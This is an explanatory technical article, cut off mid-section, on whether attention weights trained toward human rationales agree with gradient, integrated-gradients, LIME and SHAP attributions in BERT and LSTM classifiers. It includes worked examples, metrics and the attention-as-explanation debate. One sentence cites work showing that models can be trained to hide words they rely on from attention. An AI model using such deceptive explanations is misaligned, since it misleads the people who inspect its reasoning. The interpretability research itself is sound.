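# Do other attribution methods agree with attention that was trained on human rationales?

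## What is being compared, and how is agreement measured?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Suppose a person reads the sentence "the plot is utterly dull", labels it negative and marks the words "utterly dull" as the reason. Those marked words are the human rationale. A classifier reads the same sentence and also labels it negative, and a researcher wants to know which words its label depended on. Scoring the five words in two ways gives two different answers (the numbers here are only illustrative):

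| | the | plot | is | utterly | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention | .05 | .10 | .05 | .30 | .50 |
| Gradient scores | .05 | .45 | .10 | .15 | .25 |

The attention weights rank "dull" and "utterly" highest, as the annotator did, while the gradient scores rank "plot" highest. Both rows describe the same prediction by the same model.

Procedures of this kind are attribution methods. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines an attribution method as one that determines how much each input feature contributes to a chosen output of the network. In text, the features are words or pieces of words. Attention has a practical advantage over most other attributions because its weights are already part of the network, so researchers can train them directly. Several groups have trained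 them to concentrate on the words in human rationales, hoping for classifiers that handle unfamiliar text better and depend less on spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Whether the gradient scores would then also move from "plot" to "utterly dull" is a separate question.

### Attention and its supervision

Most of the classifiers in this literature are variants of BERT, a transformer network that Google released in 2018. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a word's new vector depends partly on a weighted average over all the words in the text, whose weights are called attention weights. They are never negative and sum to one. Each layer computes several such averages in parallel, in units called heads. The smaller standard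 version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 tables of weights for each sentence, each with a row for every word.

Researchers need one number per word, and they usually take it from the attention weights that run from BERT's classification token to the words. BERT adds this token to every text, and the classifier computes the label from the token's final vector. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, explain that researchers usually supervise these weights because they expect them to change most when the model learns a classification task. Researchers agree less on which layers and heads to supervise. Some supervise all of them, others a fraction of the heads in every layer, and others only the final layer. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, average over the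 heads of the final layer. An attribution like this one, which comes from a single layer, is called local, while a whole-network attribution takes in the computation of all or most layers.

Attention supervision adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_class + λ · L_attention

L_class is the ordinary penalty for predicting the wrong label. L_attention measures how far the attention weights are from the human rationale, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The rationale is used only in training, so the model receives only the text at test time.

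An annotator's marks are zeros and ones, while attention weights sum to one, so the marks first have to become a distribution. For attention, Ferreira and colleagues divide each mark by the number of marked words, which turns (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 0, .5, .5). Herrewijnen and colleagues instead use the softmax function, which exponentiates each entry and divides by the sum of the results. This gives about .32 for each marked word and .12 for each of the others. The softmax target is much weaker because it leaves over a third of the attention on unmarked words in this example, and would leave about seven eighths on them in a 100-word text with five marked words.

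Three measures of distance are common. With the target (0, 0, 0, .5, .5) and the attention weights in the table, they come out as follows:

- Mean absolute error averages the absolute differences: (.05 + .10 + .05 + .20 + 0) / 5 = .08.
- Mean squared error averages the squared differences, which gives .011.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions by the logarithm of their ratio. Summing target × ln(target / attention) over the words gives .26.

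These values differ by more than a factor of twenty, so a λ that suits one measure can be far too large or too small for another. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that the best λ varied greatly with the loss function and the size of the training set. Ferreira and colleagues used mean absolute error and tried λ values of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 in their standard set-up.

The guided attribution is the one used in the training loss. Non-guided attributions are those that researchers compute on the trained model and that played no part in the loss. In most work on this question, the guided attribution is attention, though Ferreira and colleagues also guide other attributions.

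### Four other ways to score the words

**Gradient × input.** The gradient of the output with respect to an input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. A word enters the network as a vector x, so a common version of its score is the sum, over the vector's coordinates, of each coordinate times its gradient:

score = Σₖ xₖ · ∂F/∂xₖ

where F is the model's output for the label. The idea comes from linear models, where a coefficient times a feature's value is that feature's share of the total. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out a flaw in it with the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, although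 the input is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. A classifier that is already certain of its label can be flat in the same way.

**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to add up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over steps approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of it. For text, they recommend a baseline in which every word vector is zero. No actual sentence corresponds to that baseline, but they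 justify it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

**LIME.** The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It needs no gradients. The procedure deletes random sets of words from the text, giving variants such as "plot is dull" and "the utterly", and records the classifier's output f(z) for each variant z. It then fits a simple linear model g, which predicts the output from the presence or absence of each word, by minimising

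Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the variant and the original text grows, so variants with few words removed count most. A cap on the number of words in g keeps the explanation short. The coefficients of g are the word scores.

LIME uses random sampling, so two runs on the same model can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise because it weights the samples, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. When two models are compared, their LIME scores would therefore differ somewhat even if the models were identical.

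**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Start with no words, add them one at a time, and note how much each changes the output when it arrives. The change depends on which words are already there, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

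Here M is the number of words, S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i, and f(S) is the expected output when the model has only the words in S. Suppose there are two words, and the probability of "negative" is .5 with neither, .5 with "utterly" alone, .8 with "dull" alone and .9 with both. "Dull" adds .3 if it comes first and .4 if it comes second, so its score is the average, .35. "Utterly" adds 0 or .1, so it scores .05. The two scores sum to .40, the difference between .5 and .9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

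Calculating Shapley values exactly requires every subset of the words, which means 32 subsets for a five-word sentence and over 33 million for one of 25 words. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, therefore samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, with weights that recover the Shapley values. With five words, each subset of one or four words gets a weight of .20, and each subset of two or three gets .067. LIME gives high weight only to variants close to the full text, and Lundberg and Lee show that its usual settings don't recover Shapley values.

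Even methods with similar guarantees can divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns all of the credit to the first input, because only that input determines the result along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value splits the credit evenly. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which is a reason not to treat any single method as the correct one.

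All four methods have a property that attention lacks, which Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. A method has this property if it gives identical attributions for any two networks that produce equal outputs for all inputs, even if their internals differ. Sundararajan and colleagues show that gradients and integrated gradients have it, and say that LIME's general approach does too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy it. We can call such methods "function-only". DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass relevance scores backwards through the layers, are not function-only because they can give different attributions for equivalent networks.

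The property needs a small qualification for text. Gradients treat the word vectors as the input, so they depend on the outputs for vectors that match no real word. Two classifiers could therefore give the same outputs for every possible text and still have different gradients. LIME and SHAP need only the outputs for versions of the text with words missing or replaced.

Attention weights are internal to a network, and they can change while its outputs stay nearly the same. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that attention alone gives an incomplete picture in a recurrent network, because a word can also influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state.

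### Plausibility and faithfulness

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, distinguishes two senses in which an attribution can be good. Plausibility is how well the attribution matches the human rationale. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used for its prediction. If the model in the example did react mainly to "plot", perhaps because bad reviews in its training data mention plots more often, the gradient scores are faithful but implausible.

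Plausibility is easy to measure wherever annotators have marked the texts. Faithfulness is harder, since nobody has a list of the words the model really used. DeYoung and colleagues approach it through reliance, the amount by which a prediction changes when words go missing. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on text x, and let r be the words that an attribution ranks highest. Then

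comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Say the model gives "negative" a probability of .95 on the full sentence, .55 on "the plot is" and .90 on "utterly dull". For r = "utterly dull", comprehensiveness is .95 − .55 = .40 and sufficiency is .95 − .90 = .05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the attribution's top words lowers the probability substantially. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means that those words alone give almost the same probability as the full sentence.

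Both measures require a decision about how many words r contains. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average length of the human rationales in the dataset or average the result over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. A more serious problem is that removing words leaves text like "the plot is", which nobody would write as a sentence in a review. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection about images: a score may drop after part of the input is removed because the network has never seen anything like the damaged input. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are therefore rather indirect evidence about faithfulness.

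DeYoung and colleagues scored attention and LIME on a single film-review model. Attention agreed better with the human rationales (.417 against .280 on the AUPRC metric, defined below), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (.187 against .129). Relying on only one of these measures would therefore lead a researcher to pick a different method than relying on the other.

### Scoring the match with the rationale

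The main metric in the tests of attention supervision is the plausibility AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that an attribution ranks a random rationale word above a random non-rationale word. "The plot is utterly dull" has two rationale words and three others, so its AUC is the share of the six possible pairs in which the rationale word ranks higher.

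The attention scores for "utterly" (.30) and "dull" (.50) are both higher than those for "the" (.05), "plot" (.10) and "is" (.05). All 6 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 1.0. The gradient scores for "utterly" (.15) and "dull" (.25) are both higher than those for "the" (.05) and "is" (.10) but lower than that for "plot" (.45). Only 4 of the 6 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is .67. Random scores give an average AUC of .5. Some papers multiply AUC by 100, so chance is 50.

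AUC depends only on how the attribution ranks the words. The attention weights in the example already have a perfect AUC, although the supervision loss is above zero. Further training toward equal weights on "utterly" and "dull" would lower the loss without changing the AUC. An AUC below .5 means that the attribution tends to rank the rationale words below the rest.

Other metrics appear beside it:

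- AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, moves a cut-off down the ranking and records what share of the words above it are rationale words (precision) against what share of the rationale it has captured (recall).
- Token F1 selects a fixed set of words and takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The gradient scores' top two words are "plot" and "dull", one of them correct, so token F1 is .5.
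- IoU F1 works on stretches of text. A selected stretch counts as a match if its overlap with a human one, divided by their union, exceeds .5. "Dull" against "utterly dull" scores exactly .5 and just misses.

Ferreira and colleagues note that AUC can make agreement look better than it is when the rationale is a small part of a long text, so they add average precision, a close relative of AUPRC, and recall among the top k words. The chance level for AUPRC depends on how much of the text the annotators marked. In ERASER, random scores reached an AUPRC of .014 on long medical articles and .594 on short commonsense questions. LIME's .544 on the commonsense questions was therefore worse than random, though it would be well above chance on the medical articles.

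### The test

Before the BERT experiments, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared two convolutional networks, an earlier kind of text classifier, on film reviews. Both networks gave each sentence of a review a weight, but only one learned its weights from human rationales. For each of 166 test reviews that both had classified correctly, crowd workers saw the three top-weighted sentences from each network and chose the set that better supported the label. They preferred the supervised network's sentences for 43.47% of the reviews and the other network's for 20.48%, and rated the two equal for 36.14%.

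This is decent evidence that supervision makes the weights more convincing to people, but it doesn't show whether the model's use of words changed. The workers judged plausibility, or how well the sentences supported the label, and those sentences were selected using the weights that had been trained toward human choices. Strout and colleagues computed no second attribution on the supervised network. They also noticed, in a sample too small to be conclusive, that when both networks got a review wrong, the supervised one tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one.

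A direct test needs two models that differ only in the supervision. A researcher trains one with the attention loss and one without it, on the same texts and labels, then computes each non-guided attribution on both and compares the results. A higher AUC for attention shows only that the training worked on its target. The change in AUC for another method, such as integrated gradients, between the unsupervised and supervised models is more informative. The unsupervised model is necessary because gradient scores may already match human rationales fairly well before any rationale training, so a good AUC afterward might not reflect any improvement.

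Ferreira and colleagues add a check that doesn't involve the annotators. They apply one attribution method to a supervised and an unsupervised model and compute the Kendall rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is high when both sets put most pairs of words in the same order. This can detect changes that AUC misses, such as a swap in scores between two words the annotators didn't mark. Because two runs of the same training differ somewhat by chance, they train 15 models per condition from different random starting points and use the correlation between pairs of unsupervised models as the baseline. By this measure, supervision has affected a method's scores only if supervised models correlate less with unsupervised models than unsupervised models do with each other.

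Herrewijnen and colleagues instead vary the training target. They train some models with an attention loss that targets human rationales and others with one that targets randomly chosen words. The random words match the rationale words in number and, where the text allows, fall outside the rationale. If SHAP scores moved toward the rationale equally in both groups, the extra loss term would be the cause, not the annotators' choice of words.

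## How can attention change while the prediction does not?

In a 12-layer network, the top layer receives vectors, called hidden states, that the eleven earlier layers have revised. Each word position has one hidden state, but it can contain information from many words. In "the plot is utterly dull", for example, the hidden state at "dull" may also carry information about "plot". Attention in the top layer weights these hidden states, but researchers read the weights as scores for single words.

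Mixing also happens in the LSTM (long short-term memory), the recurrent network used in most early work on this question. An LSTM reads a text word by word, updating its hidden state at each one. A bidirectional LSTM reads in both directions, so every hidden state can depend on every word. Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021) conclude in *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models* that attention scores can at best describe what matters at the attention layer, not in the layers below it.

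### The output as a weighted average

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, analyse an LSTM classifier in which attention averages the hidden states hᵢ and a linear classifier (weights w, bias b) turns the average into a logit z. The logit is the number that the model converts into a probability, and here a positive logit means a positive label. Because the attention weights αᵢ sum to one, the classifier can move inside the sum:

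z = w · (Σ αᵢhᵢ) + b = Σ αᵢ(w · hᵢ + b) = Σ αᵢvᵢ

Each vᵢ is the logit that the model would give if all of the attention fell on position i.

If every vᵢ equals the same number v, then z = v Σ αᵢ = v, whatever the attention weights are. If the vᵢ are nearly equal, changing the weights barely changes z, because a weighted average lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged. For example, if all the vᵢ lie between 3.8 and 4.1, no redistribution of attention can change the logit by more than 0.3.

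The gradients behave in the same way. Both vᵢ and αᵢ depend on the word vectors xⱼ, so the product rule gives two sums:

∂z/∂xⱼ = Σ αᵢ ∂vᵢ/∂xⱼ + Σ vᵢ ∂αᵢ/∂xⱼ

If the vᵢ are equal for this text and all nearby inputs, the second sum is v times the derivative of Σ αᵢ, which is zero because the weights always sum to one. In the first sum, every ∂vᵢ/∂xⱼ is the same, so the sum reduces to ∂v/∂xⱼ. The result contains no attention weights, so training could move attention anywhere without changing the gradients.

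BERT is more complicated than this equation. It has several heads per layer, and each layer adds the classification token's previous vector to the output of attention before further nonlinear steps. Because of that addition, information about the label can bypass the top layer's attention, so attention there probably has even less control over the output than it does in the equation.

### A three-word example

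An annotator might mark "moving" as the reason for a positive label on the review "Spielberg film moving". A model could also have learned "Spielberg" as a spurious cue, because reviews that mention him were mostly positive in its training data. In this example, "Spielberg" contributes 3 to the logit, "film" 0 and "moving" 1.

With full mixing, each hidden state carries the contributions of all three words, so v = (4, 4, 4). Without mixing, each carries only its own word's contribution, so v = (3, 0, 1). With partial mixing, each might carry all of its own word's contribution and half of the other words', so v = (3.5, 2, 2.5). Attention supervision then moves the weights from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) to (.05, .05, .90). The table shows what each word contributes to the logit with attention held fixed, so it leaves out the second sum above.

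| Mixing | Attention | Spielberg | film | moving | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Equal | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Full | Supervised | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Half | Equal | 2.00 | 0 | .67 | 2.67 |
| Half | Supervised | 1.58 | 0 | .95 | 2.53 |
| None | Equal | 1.00 | 0 | .33 | 1.33 |
| None | Supervised | .15 | 0 | .90 | 1.05 |

In all three cases, the attention weights' mean absolute error against the rationale falls from .44 to .07, and their plausibility AUC rises from .5 to 1.0. The word contributions have an AUC of .5 in every row but the last, because "moving" ranks above "film" and below "Spielberg". Even with half mixing, "Spielberg" is still clearly the most important word after its attention is cut by 85%.

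When "moving" is replaced with "dull", which contributes −1, the fully mixed model gives a logit of 2 and still classifies the review as positive, with or without supervision. The unmixed model gives .67 before supervision and −.75 after it, so its classification changes from positive to negative with supervision.

Full mixing also lets training reduce the attention loss without raising the classification loss, because the logit stays at 4 when attention moves. There is therefore no pressure to change the contribution of "Spielberg". Ferreira and colleagues propose essentially this explanation for supervised attention in the top layer, where implausible computations can remain in lower layers that the attention loss doesn't reach. Their layer-by-layer measurements fit this explanation.

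However, the hidden states must agree on the label while still differing in something that identifies the word at each position. The network computes its attention weights from these states, so identical states would receive identical weights, and no training could move attention to "moving". The states can differ without changing the label because the classifier uses only one direction in a vector of several hundred numbers, which leaves plenty of room for other information.

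### How much mixing do real classifiers have?

BERT seems to meet that condition. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) passed 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset through the pre-trained model and used gradients to measure how much each input word contributed to each hidden state. They found that hidden states strongly mixed information from different words. A word's contribution to its own hidden state shrank from layer to layer, but usually remained the largest. They also trained a function that could usually recover the original word from its hidden state, though less reliably in later layers.

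Full mixing is therefore a limiting case, not a literal description of BERT. But Brunner and colleagues studied the pre-trained model without further training on a task such as sentiment classification, so we can't tell from their results how similar the vᵢ become in a sentiment classifier.

Tutek and Šnajder measured this in LSTM classifiers by converting each vᵢ into a probability. For one sentence from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film-review extracts, most positions gave nearly the same probability as the whole model. The averages over whole datasets are less extreme. A probability of .5 favours neither label, and the average position gave the correct label .71 on SST and .89 on short news items, but only .63 on full-length film reviews from IMDB and .57 on hospital records of patients with anaemia.

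The effect of attention on accuracy varied in a similar way. When Tutek and Šnajder replaced the trained attention weights with equal ones, the F1 score for the predicted labels (out of 100) fell by 2.3 points on the news items and 2.8 on SST, but by 10.0 on IMDB and 21.6 on the anaemia records. Attention matters for some tasks, particularly those with long texts.

Attention appears to matter less in deeper models. With three LSTM layers instead of one, the same replacement lowered the score by .7 points on SST and 1.2 on IMDB, and did not lower it on the news items. Tutek and Šnajder call these results far from conclusive, and LSTM layers mix information differently from transformer layers. Still, the direction of the change matches what the derivation predicts if each layer adds mixing.

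Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar a text's hidden states are to each other. Their metric, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of the text's hidden states. It is 1 if they all point in the same direction. The conicity of LSTM classifiers ranged from .43 to .77 across datasets. On IMDB it was .69, compared with .08 for randomly oriented vectors.

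A cosine of .69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which seems wide for the "narrow cone" in which Mohankumar and colleagues say such states lie. Conicity also reflects every direction of the vectors, while the label depends on only one. Conicity is weaker evidence for equal vᵢ than Tutek and Šnajder's probabilities, although Mohankumar and colleagues found that shuffling the attention weights barely changed these models' outputs. Training can reduce the mixing, which makes predictions more sensitive to attention.

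If mixing information across words makes attention disagree with other attributions, the two should agree better in a model without mixing. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared bidirectional LSTMs with a simpler model that computes each hidden state from one word alone. For each text, they calculated the Kendall rank correlation between attention and gradient scores. The correlations averaged about .39 for the LSTM and .69 for the simpler model on SST, .37 and .65 on IMDB, and .1 and .65 on sorting newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey.

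Part of this gap comes from the method. Jain and Wallace held attention fixed when they took gradients, because they wanted to know how the output responds to a word when its attention stays as shown in the heatmap. In the simpler model, the gradient for word j is then αⱼ ∂vⱼ/∂xⱼ, which includes the attention weight as a factor, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. Their second comparison avoids this problem. They removed one word at a time, let the model recompute its attention, and recorded the change in output. Attention still agreed better with these changes in the simpler model, by about .375 on average. This is good evidence that mixing accounts for much of the disagreement, at least in these small networks.

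Mixing can't account for all of it, because attention is only one factor in αᵢvᵢ. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives exact expressions for gradient and LIME scores in a classifier with a single attention layer, where no earlier layer has mixed the words. The scores still differ considerably from attention. In one of the paper's sentiment examples, every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient × input showed that it counted against a positive label. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show this. Attention also ranked "popular" as the most important word, which no other method did.

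### Different attention, same output

Attention can also change without affecting the output when the vᵢ are quite different. With v = (1, 2, 3), the weights (.25, .50, .25) and (.45, .10, .45) both give a logit of 2. A text of n words has n weights, and keeping the logit and the sum of the weights constant imposes only two conditions, so attention can still change in n − 2 directions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, make a similar point about two-label classifiers, which combine the weights for an average IMDB review of 179 tokens (words or pieces of words) into one number.

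Brunner and colleagues prove the stronger result that an attention head's weights can change while its whole output vector stays the same. The head outputs a weighted average of one vector per token, and in the smaller standard BERT these vectors span at most 64 dimensions. In a text of more than 64 tokens, some of the vectors must be combinations of others, so attention can shift among them without changing the output. In a 128-token text, there are at least 63 independent ways to shift the weights like this, even though they must sum to one.

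The result applies more to film reviews of ordinary length than to SST sentences, which average about 19 tokens. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) confirms the proof and says the problem is real for relatively long inputs. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that Brunner and colleagues analysed the step that averages the vectors but not the earlier step that computes the weights. So even if a set of weights would leave the output unchanged, the network may not be able to produce it.

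Unlike full mixing, such coincidences leave a difference between the two models that gradients, SHAP and LIME could detect. If the words in the (1, 2, 3) example are unmixed, their contributions change from (.25, 1.00, .75) to (.45, .20, 1.35) while the logit stays at 2. The models agree on this text but would disagree on many others.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether ordinary training can find such solutions. They trained LSTM classifiers to reproduce the predictions of an existing model while moving their attention as far from that model's attention as possible. They measured the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about .69. On SST, they raised the average distance from .075 to .514, while the average difference in predicted probability rose only from .032 to .036. On IMDB, the distance rose from .043 to .405 and the difference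 in probability from .011 to .014. F1 didn't fall on either dataset.

On the diabetes records, attention could change less before performance dropped. F1 barely fell at a distance of .409, but at .646 it had dropped from .779 to .690. Jain and Wallace suggest that such exceptions occur because a few words in these records indicate diabetes with high precision, so attention has to fall on them.

This experiment is fairly close to attention supervision, since an extra loss term changes a model's attention during training. But it used no human rationales, and its target was distance from the old attention weights, which many different distributions can meet. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that researchers can even train a model to give little attention to words it still uses.

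### The dispute over attention as explanation

These results come from a wider dispute about whether attention explains predictions. Jain and Wallace argued that it generally doesn't, because a faithful explanation should correlate with other measures of importance, and very different attention should produce a different prediction. In one negative film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the model's output remained .01. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen the new weights directly, separately for each text, whereas a trained network computes them with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the model. They also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. To show that attention contains useful information, they used the weights from an LSTM to guide a simple classifier that saw each word without context.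 On IMDB, this classifier reached an F1 of .905 with the LSTM's ordinary weights, .863 with equal weights and .700 with weights that they had trained to be different from the ordinary ones. But they found the weak correlations between attention and other measures convincing, and agreed that their own results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. Lopardo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither side had definitive theoretical support. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites both sides, then treats attention over sentences as a useful explanation.

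Both sides of the dispute agree that trained models can have very different attention and nearly the same predictions. For attention supervision, this matters more than the dispute itself, because it means that moving attention onto the rationale doesn't guarantee any other change.

### What this means for other attribution methods

If supervision changes attention but leaves the model's input–output function exactly the same, as in the fully mixed example, then gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP values must also stay the same. LIME scores must too, apart from variation due to random sampling. This follows from implementation invariance, which means that a method's results depend only on the model's input–output function.

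For gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues derive the property from the chain rule. If an input g affects an output f through some internal quantity h, then ∂f/∂g = (∂f/∂h)(∂h/∂g), so calculating the gradient through h gives the same result as calculating it directly. Integrated gradients also have the property because they only add up such gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues also explain how two equivalent networks could arise in practice. A network with more degrees of freedom than it needs may have two sets of parameters that produce the same function, and training can end at either. An attention loss could favour the set whose attention resembles the rationale.

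Real models are never exactly equivalent, but small differences in their outputs change SHAP values only slightly. Each SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S), so if no output changes by more than .01, no SHAP value can change by more than .02. Gradients have no such bound, since two functions can have nearly equal values and quite different slopes. A small change in gradient scores after supervision is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from repeated runs.

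A model's function can change while its accuracy stays the same. In the unmixed example, the model labels "Spielberg film moving" positive before and after supervision, but the most important word changes from "Spielberg" to "moving". Function-only methods can detect such a change even when test accuracy does not change.

Other methods use the network's internals. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers. ALTI estimates how much each vector contributes to the vectors in the next layer, then combines these estimates across layers. DecompX splits each hidden state into parts that belong to different input words and follows those parts through the network. All three cover more of the computation than top-layer attention does, but none depends only on the function the network computes. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) notes that two networks can represent the same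 function even though their first layers differ greatly, so a method that uses the structure may reflect details that don't affect the model's decisions.

Rollout shows how this could happen in the Spielberg example. Suppose that in the layer below, each position attends to itself with weight .50 and to the other two with weight .25 each. In its simplest form, rollout multiplies the weights of the two layers and adds up the results for each word. With equal attention in the top layer, every word scores ⅓. With supervised attention, "Spielberg" and "film" score .26 each and "moving" scores .48. If all the vᵢ are 4, the model's function hasn't changed, and "Spielberg" still contributes three times as much to the logit as "moving".

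## How far do attribution methods agree before any rationale training?

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction, even in models that have never been trained on human rationales. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. They used attention rollout for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and ordinary attention weights for a bidirectional LSTM. They trained each model three times with different random seeds and scored 500 test texts per run.

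Their metric was the Kendall rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A correlation of .14 means that they agree on the order of 57% of the pairs, when random scores would agree on 50%. These are the averages for the two film-review datasets:

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT, SST | DistilBERT, IMDB | LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB |
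|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | .14 | .13 | .13 | .20 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | .05 | .18 | .11 | .22 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | .29 | .11 | .50 | .65 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | .05 | .14 | .87 | .73 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | .50 | .55 | .97 | .94 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | .04 | .11 | .81 | .70 |

Attention correlates weakly with the other attribution methods in both the LSTM and DistilBERT. The other methods agree fairly well with each other in the LSTM, but in DistilBERT only those that share most of their calculation do. Even in the LSTM, the correlation between LIME and integrated gradients was only .21 to .33 on three tasks that involve comparing two texts.

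Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, compared in the last row, both approximate SHAP values, yet they rank DistilBERT's words almost independently of each other. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, while Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which isn't a function-only method. Two studies that report "SHAP scores" may therefore have measured quite different things.

### Do some methods always agree best?

The LSTM results also differ between studies. Mohankumar and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of .62 between attention and integrated gradients on SST, and .71 between attention and gradients. Training the LSTM to keep its hidden states more distinct raised these to .79 and .83. Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few words with large scores, while Kendall correlation counts every pair of words equally. But Neely and colleagues also tried Pearson correlation and got similar results, so the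 metric probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Mohankumar and colleagues also converted the attributions into distributions, which have no negative scores, and this could make them look more like attention.

Studies also disagree about which methods are closest to each other. On text, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that gradient-based methods agreed most with each other. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found the best agreement between LIME and a version of SHAP, and put every comparison with integrated gradients or gradient × input in the lowest-agreement group. Attention is not always the outlier. In text summarisation, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that attention and a gradient version of SHAP had the highest Spearman correlation (.44), while LIME correlated with that version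 of SHAP at only .17.

Recent measurements on newer models still show a lot of disagreement. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, applied five methods to a model with about 400 million parameters. For each pair of methods, they compared the 20 highest-scoring tokens from each and divided the number that both selected by the number that either selected. The average was .27, which corresponds to sharing eight or nine tokens out of 20. SHAP and LIME averaged .31, and SHAP and an attention–gradient combination averaged .19. The overall average is well above chance for a long abstract, but it comes from only five abstracts, one per disease category. Agreement was highest for the cancer abstract (.33) and lowest for the one on general conditions (.17), the category that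 the model classified worst, but that difference could easily be due to the individual texts.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports that LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same item first in only about 20% of 10,880 examples, though the items were candidate explanations rather than words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports better agreement on SST, where SHAP and two gradient-based methods correlated at .42 to .80. These methods scored 116 features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from a model's internal activations. This suggests that agreement depends partly on the units that the methods score.

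### Why the methods disagree

Suppose each word adds a fixed amount to the output, whatever the other words are. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME then all recover that amount, provided they treat a missing word the same way and LIME has no cap on the number of words. They can differ when words interact.

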